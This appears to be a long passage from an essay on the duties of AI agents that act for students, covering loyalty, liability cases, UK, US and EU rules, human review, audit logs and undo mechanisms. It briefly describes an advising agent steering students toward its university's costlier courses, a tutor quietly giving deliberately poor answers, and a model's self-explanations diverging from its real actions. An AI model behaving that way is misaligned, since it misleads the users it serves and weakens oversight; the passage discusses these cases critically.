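> Your timetable has not changed. You need Statistics 201 to graduate in May, but it is full and clashes with History 110, which you are taking now. Dropping History 110 would take you from 12 credits to 9, so you would no longer count as full-time. Your Pell Grant for this term could fall from $3,000 to $2,250, and you could lose your state scholarship, which requires 12 credits. You also might not get your place in History 110 back. I suggest staying in History 110 and asking your adviser whether another course would meet the requirement. I have drafted an email for you to check, and it does not mention your financial aid. I also suggest confirming the aid figures with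 the financial aid office before dropping a course.

The Pell Grant is the main US federal grant for undergraduates from low-income families. Its amount depends partly on how many credits a student takes, and 9 credits is 75% of a full-time load of 12. The notice uses "could" because the effect depends on when she drops the course and on the date her college sets enrolment for aid purposes. If the agent can't see her award, it should give the percentage and state that it doesn't have the amount.

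The student may read all this and still want to drop history, perhaps because she is failing it. The agent should then do as she asks, since the notice was meant to inform her decision.

### When interests conflict

#### A university agent and tuition revenue

A university that runs an advising agent also collects tuition. Suppose the student could take the missing course at a community college in the summer for $500, and her own university charges $1,400. If the credits would transfer, a loyal agent would show her both courses. An agent that listed only the university's course would be steering her, even if everything on its list were accurate.

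A university's agent may come to discourage transfers that would be good for some students, even if nobody programmes it to raise revenue. This can happen if the university judges the agent by how many students stay enrolled and staff gradually adjust it to improve that number. Human advisers also work for the university and can be biased, but a biased setting in the agent can affect every student rather than only those who see a particular adviser.

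A university can test for this bias by, for example, inventing 100 student files in which the best option is cheaper elsewhere and counting how often the agent mentions that option. If the university wants an agent that covers only its own courses, the agent should tell students so on the screen. Similarly, under the Restatement, a person who acts for two parties with opposing interests generally needs both to know and agree.

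#### A tutor asked to do the homework

A student has a graded problem set due at midnight and tells an AI tutor to solve it. The tutor doesn't owe her obedience here, because she can't authorise it to do work that she must do herself. It should refuse openly and offer help that the course allows, such as working through a similar problem. It shouldn't pretend to cooperate while giving her deliberately poor answers.

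An ungraded practice problem is different. After three failed attempts, a full solution may teach her more than another hint.

The tutor also learns that the student tried to cheat. If she chose the tutor and pays for it, it should not disclose this. If the university runs it and instructors can read the conversations, the university should warn students that they can before students type their first question.

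#### A child's wishes and interests

An adult user usually decides for herself what is in her interest, but parents and schools make some of those decisions for a child. Suppose a 12-year-old asks her school's agent to move her out of advanced maths because her friends are in another class. The agent shouldn't submit the change or dismiss her request. It can explain who decides and offer to send them her reasons in her own words.

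Confidentiality can conflict with a user's safety. Suppose a 13-year-old tells a school's homework agent that her stepfather hits her, and begs it to tell nobody. She needs protection, but an automatic alert to her parents could put her in more danger. The agent should never promise secrecy. It should tell her that it is alerting a trained member of staff, who can decide whom to contact.

US states require teachers to report suspected abuse, but those laws don't require an AI agent to do so. The school therefore has to decide in advance who receives the agent's alerts, including those sent at night.

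### When the agent is wrong

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its software tells a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. In fact, the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and it refused to pay.

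British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers reasonable care but had not taken enough care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

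A student could make a similar argument if her university's agent told her that 9 credits still counted as full-time and she lost her grant. A link to the aid office's website might not protect the university, just as the link to the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though, and *Moffatt* concerned a false statement rather than an unwanted action. The chatbot also acted for the airline, not the passenger. The case therefore supports a deployer's duty of care to the people its software advises, but doesn't establish a duty of loyalty to them.

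Later US rulings differ in what they mean for providers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. This early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

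In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Such warnings should count for less when an agent acts, because an agent that mistakenly drops a student's course harms the student whether or not anyone believed its output.

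The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling for Perplexity treated a shopping agent as the user's tool, but it concerned who had accessed Amazon's website. It didn't decide what Perplexity owes a user whose agent buys the wrong thing.

### Duties that regulators can enforce

#### The United Kingdom

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 makes a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA tells businesses to do four main things:

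- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
- train and test agents to respect customers' rights, such as refunds and cancellation;
- have people check regularly that the agent is making correct decisions;
- fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. UK universities generally have to follow consumer law when they deal with students, so a university whose agent misled applicants about fees could face action.

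According to TLT's *Agentic AI*, the CMA is likely to be concerned about an agent that pressures or misleads people, whether the behaviour comes from its code, its prompts or the way it optimises. A university could not excuse a biased advising agent by showing that nobody intended the bias.

The March guidance is mainly for businesses that use agents to serve customers. On 30 October, the four members of the DRCF (the CMA and the regulators for financial conduct, data protection and communications) issued a joint statement on agents that people choose for themselves. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these personal agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, summarises the message as a reminder that the law still applies, especially to companies that offer agents to consumers. On this view, a provider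 can't escape responsibility by pointing to its agent's autonomy. The DRCF had also pointed out in March that an agent working across platforms can trigger data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once.

On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of companies launching personal agents. Loosemore quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

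Meta launched Muse in the UK eight days later. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reported that three of the four regulators issued statements within hours. Paul Arnold, who heads the data protection regulator, said Meta had been told before the launch that people need to properly understand what Muse does with their data and have real control over it.

#### The United States

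The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, thinks existing law is enough for now. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that, at an event in September 2026, Ferguson criticised companies for trying to avoid liability by talking about agents as if they were people. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do.

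The DRCF, by contrast, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent that acts for users. Regulators in both countries hold companies responsible either way, so the choice of word matters less than it seems. But calling the agent a tool doesn't settle what its provider owes the user.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean companies will in practice need records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such records would help the FTC investigate a company, but they wouldn't give the student a right to see what her agent did. The FTC Act generally doesn't cover non-profit universities, so a student at one would have to rely on state law, the university's own procedures or a claim like Moffatt's.

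The duties to disclose and to take care are the easiest to enforce today, because regulators can punish deception and a person who loses money through a careless statement may be able to sue. Confidentiality has strong legal support in the UK, where data protection law applies generally, but in the US that support depends on the type of data, the state and the provider's own promises. The duties to follow instructions, to stop and to report rest largely on contracts, which providers usually write to limit their own liability. Consumer law can stop a provider from hiding a commission, but in most settings it doesn't require the provider to put the user's interests first.

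### Proposed duties of loyalty

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released in draft on 29 June 2026 and then introduced in the US Senate, would create a duty of loyalty. It would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to act "on their behalf – and in their best interests" (DLA Piper, 2026). Nair reports in Forkast that the draft places duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the agent's provider rather than on the software, which matches the division of duties suggested above. Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

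In return, the platforms covered by the bill would have to let authorised agents use their functions "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). This could help an agent such as Muse, which Amazon has tried to keep out, but its provider would have to accept limits on making money from what the agent learns.

The bill would probably do little for the timetable agent. A summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) gives shopping, social media, personal finance and travel booking as examples, and the draft's definition of an agent refers to large online platforms. A university's enrolment system doesn't fit that description well.

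Senate negotiators were also working in September on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws, so users could lose some protections while gaining others.

A university can require loyalty from a vendor without waiting for Congress to act. It can write all seven duties into the contract for an advising agent, including a ban on commissions and a right to test for bias. A student who installs a browser agent lacks that bargaining power and must accept the provider's terms or choose another product.

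## Explanation, human review and appeal

If a university's agent breaks one of these duties, the student first has to find out what it did. She may then want a person to look at the decision again and, if that person stands by it, to take the matter to someone else. These are separate remedies:

- An explanation gives her the reasons for a decision but doesn't change it.
- Human review is reconsideration by a person with the authority and information to change the decision. The reviewer may work in the office that made it.
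- An appeal goes to someone independent of the original decision, who should be able to question the rule behind it as well as its application.

Suppose an agent denies a student a hardship grant because it took her family's income from an old form. An explanation would show her that the agent used $90,000 when the current figure is $40,000. A reviewer in the aid office could correct the figure and decide again. If the office says its policy is to use the old form, she needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the reviewer, who may have written the policy.

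None of these remedies gives her the authority to make the decision. Borchers and colleagues treat that authority as separate from the chance to contest a decision.

### Two school systems that people could not challenge

Houston's school district used to rate teachers partly by a value-added score, a statistical estimate of how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers' union sued.

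In May 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go to trial. Teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, so they might be unable to defend their jobs against a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. The district had also explained that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, at considerable cost, and that other teachers' scores might change. The judge did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, since the district could stop using scores that nobody could verify to make such decisions. The district agreed to stop in a settlement later that year.

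The problem with England's grading in 2020 was the appeal process. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give each pupil a predicted grade and a rank within the subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model mostly ignored the predicted grades. It calculated a spread of grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the current pupils' past attainment, and assigned them by the teachers' ranking. A brilliant pupil could therefore lose a top grade because earlier pupils at the school had done badly.

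When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Only schools could appeal, and only on limited grounds, such as wrong data or evidence that past results were a poor guide to that year's group. The unfairness of the model itself was not a ground for appeal. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exam results, but it withdrew them the same day. Two days later, after public protests, the government abandoned the model and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade.

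An agent could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If one faulty setting affects 10,000 students, and the reviewer is only allowed to check that the agent applied the setting correctly, the reviewer will uphold all 10,000 decisions.

### What the log must hold

Explanation, human review and appeal all depend on a record of what happened. An explanation can draw on a few entries, but a reviewer needs enough detail to reconstruct the decision, and an independent appeal body also needs to know whether it can trust the record.

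| Log entry | For an explanation | For human review, also | For an appeal, also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the student asked for | Her exact words and the university's instructions to the agent | Proof that nobody altered them later |
| Data read | The facts that affected the result | The records as they stood at the time | The source of each record |
| Permission used | Why the agent could act | The exact rule or token and its limits | Who set the rule, and when |
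| Action | What the agent did | Each step, including failed ones | The versions of the model and software |
| Approver | Whether a person approved it | What that person saw, and for how long | The names and notes of everyone involved |
| Result | How her position changed | Her position before and after | The reviewer's decision and reasons |

The entry for the approver is easy to neglect. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, proposed in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that organisations record what their human reviewers considered. Without that record, "reviewed by staff" could mean an hour's work or a single click.

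The student doesn't need the whole log at first. She needs a receipt, a short record of what the agent did, under which permission, and how to challenge it. For the dropped course, it might read:

> At 9:14 a.m. on 7 December, your agent dropped History 110, using your permission to "change enrolment". No person approved this. You had 12 credits and now have 9. You have until 11 December to ask the registrar for a review.

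An agent's own explanation of its actions can't replace the log. A language model asked why it dropped a course writes new text, which may sound convincing without matching what produced the action. The log records which page the agent had read and what it did next, though not everything that happened inside the model.

A detailed log is also sensitive, because it can contain copies of the student's grades, messages and health information in one place. The university has to restrict who can open it and keep it long enough for an appeal to finish.

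### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Guidance from Europe's data protection regulators gives university admission as an example of a decision with such effects.

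Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such a decision must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to health data, including a student's disability records. The regulation's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, adds that these decisions should not concern children.

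A university would struggle to rely on consent, because consent must be freely given and a student who needs a place on a course can't easily refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that an organisation could use it even if a person could have made the same decision.

#### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company.

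A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would be left without an explanation. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the company that had calculated it wouldn't owe an explanation because it hadn't made the decision.

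#### What counts as an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested she might not pay.

The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used, and how, in a form she could understand. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two interests.

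A university can apply that suggestion to an agent by changing one fact and running the case again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun is weak evidence. In an invented example, the agent recommends refusing a student in 91 of 100 runs with her real average of 2.4, and in 22 of 100 runs with an average of 2.6. These results would support telling her that a slightly higher average would probably have changed the recommendation, but they would not show that the cut-off was fair.

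#### The adviser who always agrees

Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, describes how Georgia State University checks more than 40,000 undergraduates against about 800 risk factors every day and alerts advisers when a student goes off course. The university reports that these alerts have prompted more than 250,000 meetings. An alert that leads to a conversation probably isn't a significant decision. But Dutta warns that predicting a student will fail can cause that failure if the student receives less support as a result.

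Suppose a German university's agent recommends which students may stay on a degree programme. An adviser makes the final decision and accepted all 400 recommendations last year. Removal from a degree is clearly significant, so the question is whether the adviser's role counts as human review.

The student can argue first that the adviser's approval was a formality, so the university's decision was solely automated. European regulators' guidance supports this argument because it requires more than a token gesture from a reviewer, who must have the authority and competence to change the result. She can also argue, based on the SCHUFA case, that the recommendation was itself the decision because the adviser relied on it so heavily. Her situation may differ from that case because SCHUFA was a separate company, while a university's vendor usually acts on the university's behalf. But she hardly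 needs this second argument if one organisation both runs the agent and makes the decision.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't settle this, so the university would need evidence that the adviser read the files. If it had none, and no exception applied, the removals would be unlawful. If an exception did apply, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would entitle the student to an explanation of how the agent had used her grades and attendance.

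If the adviser had considered each case properly, Article 22 would not apply, and the student would generally lose the explanation right that depends on it. She could still see her personal data. Oddly, though, a mistake by a careful adviser who had partly relied on the agent might be harder for her to trace than one by an adviser who just clicked "accept".

#### An agent the student runs herself

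Neither ruling settles whether Article 22 covers an agent that a student chooses and instructs. If the timetable student lived in Dublin, the GDPR would place no duties on her for using an agent in her own studies, because it exempts purely personal activities. The exemption doesn't cover the agent's provider, which could be responsible as a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, at least for the parts of the service it controls.

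Article 22 arguably applies because its wording covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person, whether or not the decision is hostile or comes from an institution with power over that person. No human chose to drop the student's course, and losing her full-time status could be a significant effect.

The argument against applying Article 22 is that it gives a right not to be "subject to" a decision, which suggests a decision that someone else makes about the student. She set the goal, and the agent was supposed to carry out her wishes. Applying the article to everything an agent does for its user would also treat a helpful purchase like a refused loan. This narrower reading is probably better when the student has chosen the action and the agent only carries it out. It is weaker when the provider's software makes a serious choice she never considered, as in the timetable case.

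Winning the argument might not help her much. The provider would probably rely on its contract with her or on her consent, and would then have to offer human intervention. Its staff could look at the log and apologise, but only the university could give her a seat. An explanation might help her more, especially if it gave her evidence for a petition to the registrar.

Article 22 applies more naturally to the organisation the agent deals with. If an applicant's agent submits an application and the university's software rejects it without any human involvement, the university has made the decision, even though the agent filled in the form.

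### Education under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It already bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Annex III of the Act lists four uses in education and vocational training as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning;
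- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can reach;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

An agent that grades essays or moves a pupil to a lower maths set would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but one that only finds free seats probably would not. The Act also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning they use personal data to evaluate things such as performance or behaviour. It therefore wouldn't cover an agent that ranks applicants, even if the vendor described the ranking as preparation.

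Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Under Article 26, the school or university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system logs it controls for at least six months.

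Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when a human takes a real part in the decision, so it could help the student whose careful adviser made a mistake. It wouldn't help her with an agent she runs for personal use, because the Act doesn't count her as a deployer.

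#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education. The delay covers the classification of systems as high-risk, human oversight under Article 14 and deployers' duties under Article 26.

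The text of the delay doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendments don't address keep their dates. The right to an explanation therefore appears to have applied since August 2026.

A student who relied on Article 86 today would face two difficulties. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also generally exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before then, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. A university could argue that Article 86 therefore covers almost nothing until December 2027. The student could answer that lawmakers postponed three named sections but not this right. The university's argument seems stronger, but a court would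 have to decide.

Older systems also have more time. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This deadline could affect state schools and public universities that bought their software early.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, without fitting one of the three EU exceptions. Tighter limits remain if the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data.

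In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A UK university could therefore let an agent refuse a hardship grant on financial grounds without involving a member of staff, but the student could then ask for one to intervene. If the agent had used her medical records, the university would need explicit consent or another specific legal basis.

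The change makes review after the decision much more important, because fewer decisions will need a person involved beforehand. It also puts the burden on students to complain, and a student who has just lost her grant may not have the time or confidence to do so.

### California and Colorado

Both states' rules take effect on 1 January 2027 for organisations that use automated decisions. California's rules come from its privacy law, the CCPA, and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The CCPA generally covers for-profit companies, so most public and non-profit universities fall outside it, and California's rules matter mainly for large for-profit colleges.

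For those colleges, the rules cover decisions on admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion when software substantially replaces human judgement. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The college must give notice beforehand and let students either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to perform, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

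#### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). At that point, a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could have delayed the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as its start date.

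The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions on "an education enrollment or an education opportunity" and has no exemption for small or non-profit organisations. It applies if an automated output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even when a person makes the decision. Routine scheduling and classroom personalisation fall outside it unless they materially influence access to education. If a university's own agent had dropped the course in the timetable case, the university would call this scheduling, but the student would reply that she lost her full-time status because of it.

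After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision, the software's role and the affected person's rights. That person can then have inaccurate personal data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years.

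Schools that FERPA covers may instead use their existing procedures for inspecting and amending records, along with any complaint or appeal process, if these include a reasonable way to request correction and, where applicable, reconsideration. But another sentence in the law says they needn't create a separate process if they already have one for "correction or human review". A school might argue that its FERPA amendment hearing is enough, even though that hearing can correct only the record, not the judgement based on it. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so students can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed and wasn't knowing or repeated.

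#### The rules still in draft

Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), includes an example in which a student applies for a scholarship covering tuition, room and board, and the system awards half her tuition, or $16,850. The sample notice lists her income, bank statements and high-school grades as the main reasons for the decision.

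That is better than a reference to "internal policies", which would not be enough under the draft. But she still can't tell whether a slightly higher grade average would have brought her the full award, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might entitle her to know. Under another, stricter draft rule, an organisation breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the main reasons for the system's influence. That could rule out some agents for these decisions.

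The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to students, who can't tell which ordinary violations the state will pursue.

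The laws differ most in how they treat the adviser:

| Rule | Adviser only signs off | Adviser genuinely decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Generally doesn't apply |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Apply | Generally don't apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applies to high-risk uses | Applies to high-risk uses |
| California | Applies to covered businesses | Doesn't apply |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies if the output affected the outcome |

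### Academic judgement in US courts

Elsewhere in the US, a student who contests an academic decision depends mostly on her university's procedures. At a public university she can also invoke the constitutional right to due process, but courts defer heavily to universities on academic decisions.

The leading case is *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978). A medical school dismissed Charlotte Horowitz in her final year because of poor clinical work, among other concerns. It had warned her repeatedly and arranged for seven outside doctors to assess her, only two of whom recommended that she graduate on schedule. The Supreme Court held that the school did not owe her a formal hearing. It reasoned that judging a student's work requires experts to weigh information gathered over time, that courtroom-style procedures are poorly suited to this, and that hearings could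 turn teachers and students into opponents.

In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the US Supreme Court said that judges should not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that those responsible did not "actually exercise professional judgment". A student could cite that standard against a university whose staff always accept an agent's assessment. If courts defer to universities because experts have judged the student's work, they have less reason to defer when no expert has looked at it. The university would answer that its professors chose the criteria and approved the software. That answer is stronger for a multiple-choice test than for an essay or a clinical placement.

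A charge of cheating differs from a grade because it usually depends on facts, such as who wrote the answers. Public universities owe students more procedure in disciplinary cases, including notice of the charge and a chance to respond. Students could therefore challenge an agent's suspicion score in a way that they often can't challenge a grade.

Independent appeals can have the same limit. In England and Wales, students who have used up their university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. It can examine whether the university followed a fair process, but it can't overrule academic judgement.

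### What makes human review real

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result without permission from whoever runs the agent, but formal authority isn't always enough. If a university praises advisers for clearing cases quickly and makes them justify their decisions only when they disagree with the agent, most will learn to agree. Requiring a short reason for every decision would remove that imbalance.

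Colorado's statutory definition of meaningful review doesn't mention how much time a reviewer has, though this is easy to calculate. An adviser with 10 hours to review 400 files has 90 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the adviser could review only 40. The university would then have to hire more reviewers or let the agent decide fewer serious cases.

Reviewers also need the original evidence, not just the agent's summary, because a summary that omits a medical certificate will make the refusal look correct. It helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. That takes longer, so a university might reserve it for decisions such as removal from a degree. The student should also be able to add information, since she may know something that no record contains.

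Finally, the university should measure how often review changes a decision. A low rate is ambiguous by itself, as the evidence on approval prompts showed. To interpret it, the university can give a random sample of cases to staff who can't see the agent's recommendation. Suppose they disagree with the agent in 8% of cases, while the usual reviewers overturn only 1%. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between people, which the university can estimate by having two members of staff decide the same cases separately. If those two differ in only 2% of cases, the usual reviewers are probably deferring to the agent.

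The university should count the reviews that students request separately, because those students aren't a random sample. If 200 out of 10,000 students ask for a review and 80 succeed, the overturn rate is 40%. This doesn't mean that 40% of all the decisions were wrong, but the 80 successful cases may share a fault. If they do, the university should check the decisions for the 9,800 students who didn't ask for a review and correct any with the same fault.

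Even a thorough review can come too late to save a student's seat, so the reviewer also needs the power to pause a decision or order the student's earlier position restored.

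## Undoing what an agent has done

A reviewer can order a university to give a student back her place in a course, but the order does little good if another student now has the seat. Whether anyone can reverse an agent's action depends largely on what the institution set up beforehand. It also depends on what "undo" means, because people use the word for four different remedies:

- Restoring the earlier state returns a record to exactly what it was, as when a program recovers a deleted file from a saved copy.
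- A compensating action is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. A refund offsets a payment, for example, and both stay on the bank statement.
- Holding an action delays its effect for a set time, so that someone can cancel it first.
- Paying for the loss leaves the effect in place and gives the person money instead.

A student whose agent dropped History 110 might cancel the drop before it takes effect, get the same seat back, join another section, or receive a cheque for the aid she lost. The cheque would help with her rent but wouldn't replace the credits.

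### How the mechanisms work

#### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of some data at a particular moment. The software takes one before the agent acts, compares it with the data afterwards, and copies the old version back if the user asks for it. To save space, many systems store only the parts that changed.

Snapshots work well for data that one person or organisation controls, such as a folder of essays, but they are riskier for shared records. If a university restored Monday's copy of a student's whole record to recover a dropped course, it would also erase a grade that an instructor entered on Tuesday.

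#### Staged changes

With staging, the agent appears to change the real data, but the software stores the changes separately. The user then reviews them and either commits them to the real data or discards them.

Databases have long used a similar method, called a transaction, to group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A registration system that offers a "swap" can treat dropping one course and adding another this way. If the timetable agent had used a swap, the whole change would have failed because the statistics course was full, and the student would have kept her 12 credits.

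A staged change doesn't reserve anything, so a classmate may take the free seat while the student is thinking about a swap. The university could lock the seat until she decides, but then nobody else could have it, possibly all week.

#### Compensating transactions

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed this problem in 1987. They proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, each of which takes effect at once and has a partner that offsets it. They called the sequence a saga. If steps *T*₁ to *T*ₖ succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

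*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel for a student's conference and then can't get a rental car. If she can't make the trip without one, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. She may still owe a cancellation fee, so compensating actions like these don't always fully reverse the original ones.

#### Delay windows

A delay window holds an agent's request for a set time before it takes effect. During that time, the system tells the user about the request and offers a cancel button. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, holding a message for up to 30 seconds so the user can stop it before it is sent.

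Delay suits some requests better than others. A university could hold a request to drop a course for 24 hours, so that the student keeps her seat if she cancels the request in that time. It could process requests to add a course immediately, because she might lose the seat during a delay and can usually drop an unwanted course later.

### From GoEX to newer systems

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building agents around the ability to undo their actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge an action's result than a proposed command. They accepted that some work, such as an audit report, may need the opposite approach.

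The GoEX system could reverse a database change in two ways. The AI model could write a command to undo the change, which GoEX tested on a small imitation of the database, or GoEX could keep the transaction open until the user committed it. Keeping the transaction open guaranteed a clean reversal but slowed the database. Using an undo command let other people keep working, but its reliability depended on the model that wrote it.

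For web services, GoEX prompted the model for a call that would undo the action and recorded whether it worked, so the model could be wrong once for each new kind of action. One such error may be tolerable for a chat message but not for an academic transcript. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, Patil and colleagues proposed "damage confinement", which mostly meant withholding access, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

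Later systems rely more on sagas. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions while it plans a task, and STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of its actions and undoes them in reverse order. STRATUS uses a numerical measure of severity to decide whether to reverse a group of steps, whereas SagaLLM uses an AI model to work out the recovery.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved most of this work into ordinary code. Their system does the following:

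1. It records every tool call in a permanent log, with its inputs and result.
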